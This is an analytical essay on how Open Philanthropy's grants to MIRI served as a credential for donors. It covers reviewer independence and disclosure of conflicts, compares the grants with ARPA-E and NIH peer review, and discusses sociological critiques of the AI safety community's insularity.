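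The philosopher of science who questioned the 2017 grant did not accept Open Philanthropy's judgement as a substitute for peer review. She looked for journal articles by MIRI and found none since 2015. She also feared that the press would one day cite the grant as proof that organisations close to effective altruism were not effective. She thought a weakly justified grant could harm the funder's reputation more than it helped the recipient's.

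MIRI also took GiveWell's 2012 refusal seriously. Its leaders wrote long replies, and four years later it put Karnofsky's critique first in a list of public exchanges that it said had helped to refine its views and arguments. The institute still grew after the refusal, from spending of about $500,000 a year in early 2011 to a budget of $950,000 for 2014.

Some donors wanted an assessment that did not depend on Open Philanthropy, or treated its judgement as one of several. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review* reviews a large amount of research from MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and other groups to help donors choose among them, and compares this role to GiveWell's. The blog post *2016 Donations* refers readers to Open Philanthropy's grants for another perspective, along with the recommendations of GiveWell, Animal Charity Evaluators and Giving What We Can.

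There is little sign that journalists relied on the grants as a credential. MIRI's lists of press coverage for 2016 and 2017 include the *Washington Post*, *Wired* and *Vanity Fair*, but MIRI did not credit Open Philanthropy with any of that coverage. John Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky, who had been well known for years, for a *Scientific American* blog. In 2016 a White House report on AI cited MIRI's forecasting research, which Open Philanthropy's reviewers had not examined.

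MIRI had also been gaining more conventional credentials. Two papers with MIRI co-authors appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2016. A Berkeley cybersecurity centre awarded MIRI $75,000 for a project with Stuart Russell, though MIRI had to cancel it because it could not fill the postdoctoral post in time. Donors who grew more confident in MIRI during these years may therefore have had reasons other than the funder's judgement.

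### Recommendations from people close to the funder

In December 2016, MIRI directed donors to "external endorsements" by Dewey, Beckstead, Cotton-Barratt and Ben Hoskin, an investment analyst. Dewey and Beckstead had taken part in the investigation that found MIRI's papers unimpressive. Cotton-Barratt had read its conclusions, and his endorsement was partly an argument against them. The careers charity 80,000 Hours then repeated the recommendations. A donor who counted these as five separate favourable opinions would have counted some of the same evidence more than once.

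The staff suggestions explicitly relied on personal trust. Open Philanthropy warned that its explanations were brief and informal, and did not expect to persuade individuals "unless they put a lot of weight on the judgment of the person" making the suggestion. Beckstead went further and advised donors to give their money to someone else if they knew a person likely to choose better than they would. Anyone who thought he was that person could pay into a donor-advised fund where he was one of two decision-makers.

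Donors could also question the advisers. On the EA Forum that winter, a reader considering a donation to MIRI asked Steinhardt whether he had read *Logical Induction* and whether it had changed his mind, since the donation partly depended on the answer. The same reader had cited researchers who admired another MIRI paper. When someone asked how successful and how independent of MIRI these admirers were, they turned out to be early-career researchers in other fields, and the reader toned down the claim. People in this discussion checked credentials quite carefully, though not the usual ones.

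MIRI received about $430,000 in December 2016, more than in either of the previous two Decembers, when it was running winter fundraisers. It thought the public recommendations might have motivated some of the gifts. But its own data suggested that existing donors had waited until the end of the year to give, and the recommendations appeared just when donors would have given anyway.

Cotton-Barratt's reasons show that a donor could also react against the funder's choices. He gave to MIRI partly because it had missed its fundraising target while other approaches to AI safety now had plenty of money. Open Philanthropy's larger grants to other groups had made MIRI look more neglected. He guessed that this favoured MIRI over other technical safety work by a factor of 5 to 20, though he was very unsure of the figure.

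Open Philanthropy's staff suggestions also mentioned that a broad base of supporters makes some organisations more credible. That is reasonable when the supporters have judged for themselves. But if many of them gave because of Open Philanthropy, an outsider who saw one large funder and hundreds of small donors would mistake one funder's judgement for many independent judgements.

### How independent the judges were

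The value of these opinions depends on how free the people who held them were to disagree. The judges had close ties to MIRI, though not all of these ties favoured it. Christiano had worked on MIRI's early mathematics and spoke at its 2016 colloquium, and in 2017 MIRI ran a workshop on his research agenda. But he and the other three technical advisers had just written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with two colleagues, and Open Philanthropy had said it was interested in funding related work. When the advisers compared MIRI's agenda with other safety research, the alternatives therefore included their own proposals.

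In a small field, the people best able to judge a research programme often have a rival one. This would tend to make the advisers harsher on MIRI, while friendships would make Open Philanthropy's staff kinder. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out. They may have affected different questions, because the advisers judged the mathematics and its relevance, while the staff decided how much weight to give MIRI's other qualities.

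When Muehlhauser publicly sided with Cotton-Barratt, Salamon said this reassured her about Open Philanthropy's internal culture, because staff evidently felt free to disagree. Cotton-Barratt replied that his position was not far from the funder's. Muehlhauser was also defending the organisation he had once run, so his remark is weak evidence that staff would speak up against a grant to friends.

Open Philanthropy disclosed more about its staff's relationships in 2016 than it did later. Beckstead's suggestions to donors mentioned that he had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and sat on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism, both of which he recommended. In the 2019 edition of *Open Philanthropy staff suggestions for individual donors*, Karnofsky noted that Open Philanthropy was "no longer publishing all potentially relevant relationships". It may still have dealt with conflicts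 internally, but it continued to advise the public on where to give, and readers who relied on its staff's judgement knew less about what might be influencing it. All of MIRI's grants after the first came under the newer policy.

### How ordinary research funders choose

Open Philanthropy's decisions look less unusual compared with how some public agencies work. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) studied ARPA-E, an American government agency that funds risky energy research. Outside experts score each full proposal from 1 to 5 on likely impact, technical merit, the team's qualifications and the management plan. Applicants may reply to the reviews. A programme director, who does not have to follow the scores, then recommends which proposals to fund, and the head of the agency nearly always agrees.

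Goldstein and Kearney used reviewers' scores from 2009 to 2015 to work out which proposals would have won on scores alone. About half of the projects that ARPA-E funded would not have. Directors were more likely to pick a proposal when reviewers disagreed about it, particularly when at least one reviewer strongly championed it. They also seemed to like proposals that reviewers had called "creative". The projects chosen despite low scores did as well on average as the others on short-term measures such as publications, patents and engagement with the market.

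This is close to what happened with MIRI in 2017, when one reviewer's enthusiasm outweighed the doubts of others. But the finding gives Open Philanthropy only limited support. It covers short-term results, while ARPA-E exists to find rare, transformative projects. Nobody can observe what the rejected high-scoring proposals would have achieved. ARPA-E's directors also chose among proposals for the same technical challenge, whereas Open Philanthropy assessed MIRI alone. Kearney declared that he was an investor with a firm that supports some companies ARPA-E had funded.

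ARPA-E also has safeguards that a credential needs. Its directors are technical experts who serve three-year terms, and when a director has a conflict of interest over a proposal, another director handles the review and manages any resulting project. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), the freedom to depart from reviewers' rankings is part of how the agency encourages risk-taking. An outsider who sees an ARPA-E award knows roughly what procedure produced it. By contrast, Open Philanthropy used a large review for MIRI in 2016, mainly one reader in 2017 and a committee's average in 2020, so its name stood for quite different amounts of checking.

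The evidence on how well peer reviewers forecast success is mixed. Goldstein and Kearney describe several studies of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. Li and Agha looked at nearly 30 years of grants and found in 2015 that better scores were associated with more publications and citations. Fang and colleagues reanalysed the same data a year later and found that the scores predicted results only among the very best-rated proposals. Lauer and colleagues studied grants from one of the institutes and found no link after allowing for the size of each grant. These studies could measure only the output of funded projects, so they do not show that reviewers fail to spot bad proposals.

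The findings are also about forecasts, so they bear more on the technical advisers' prediction that the Agent Foundations agenda would do little to make AI safer than on the professors' reviews of MIRI's papers. The professors were judging finished mathematics, a task that suits reviewers well, and one of them found real gaps in a proof.

Reviewers may also be too cautious. In an experiment with mock reviewers' comments, *Peer review* found that a proposal's risks predicted its score more strongly than its strengths did. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader point out in *Choose Your Moments* that agencies usually average the scores and that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ones. If four reviewers give a proposal 5, 5, 2 and 2, its average of 3.5 loses to a proposal that everybody rates 4. A funder who wants unusual successes has good reason to pay attention to the two 5s.

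Few officials use that freedom even when they have it. From 1990 to 2006 the US National Science Foundation let its staff make small exploratory grants without outside review, but the Good Science Project, an American group that studies research funding, argues that staff may be unwilling to use such authority. Open Philanthropy was less reluctant to use its discretion. Its difficulty was convincing outsiders that it had used it well.

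### A community that judges itself

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a sociological study by Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors, examines more broadly who decides what counts as knowledge in this field. They describe an "AI safety epistemic community" whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge. The study covers online forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that the community's recruitment and research reinforce each other, and that its members carry its ideas into companies, universities and government. Their main example of funding that strengthened the community is the fund set up by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, which made grants in 2022 until his exchange went bankrupt.

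Much of MIRI's history fits this description. It recruited through LessWrong, its researchers and critics argued on the EA Forum, and its funder, advisers and donors mostly shared the belief that advanced AI could be catastrophic. People who did not share that belief rarely had a say. Even in 2017, the anonymous reviewer had to be interested in AI safety for their opinion to count.

The description fits the 2016 review less well. Open Philanthropy paid eight academics who did not have to care about AI risk, and published most of what they wrote. Some of the harshest critics of MIRI's approach, including Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei, also came to belong to the community. Their shared values led members to agree on which problem mattered, but not on whether MIRI was solving it. Ahmed and her co-authors say that understanding the community's culture is crucial to evaluating its claims. That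 understanding can help explain why a claim spread so easily, but judging whether Lemma 7 has a gap takes mathematical expertise.

The paper drew few replies on LessWrong, and they were about its presentation. One reader found the introduction hard to read and could not identify its main point, and another suggested minor formatting changes. Neither addressed the criticism that the community mostly judges itself.

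More sympathetic writers have made the same charge. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that people worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, which freed them from academia's baggage but perhaps deprived them of some of its strengths. It also points out that a university laboratory could have afforded the work that led to OpenAI's first GPT model in 2018, but none did it. Academic approval is therefore an imperfect test of what will matter, as MIRI had argued for years. But a group outside academia is not necessarily right either. MIRI bet on logic and anticipated language models no better than the universities did.

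Ahmed has since made a stronger claim. According to the podcast *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, she thinks the community sustains itself by reproducing its own sense of urgency, much of it rooted in American fear that China will build AGI first. MIRI only partly fits this description. Its recent warnings are urgent, but it has drafted an international agreement to stop the race, which is hard to reconcile with wanting to win it.
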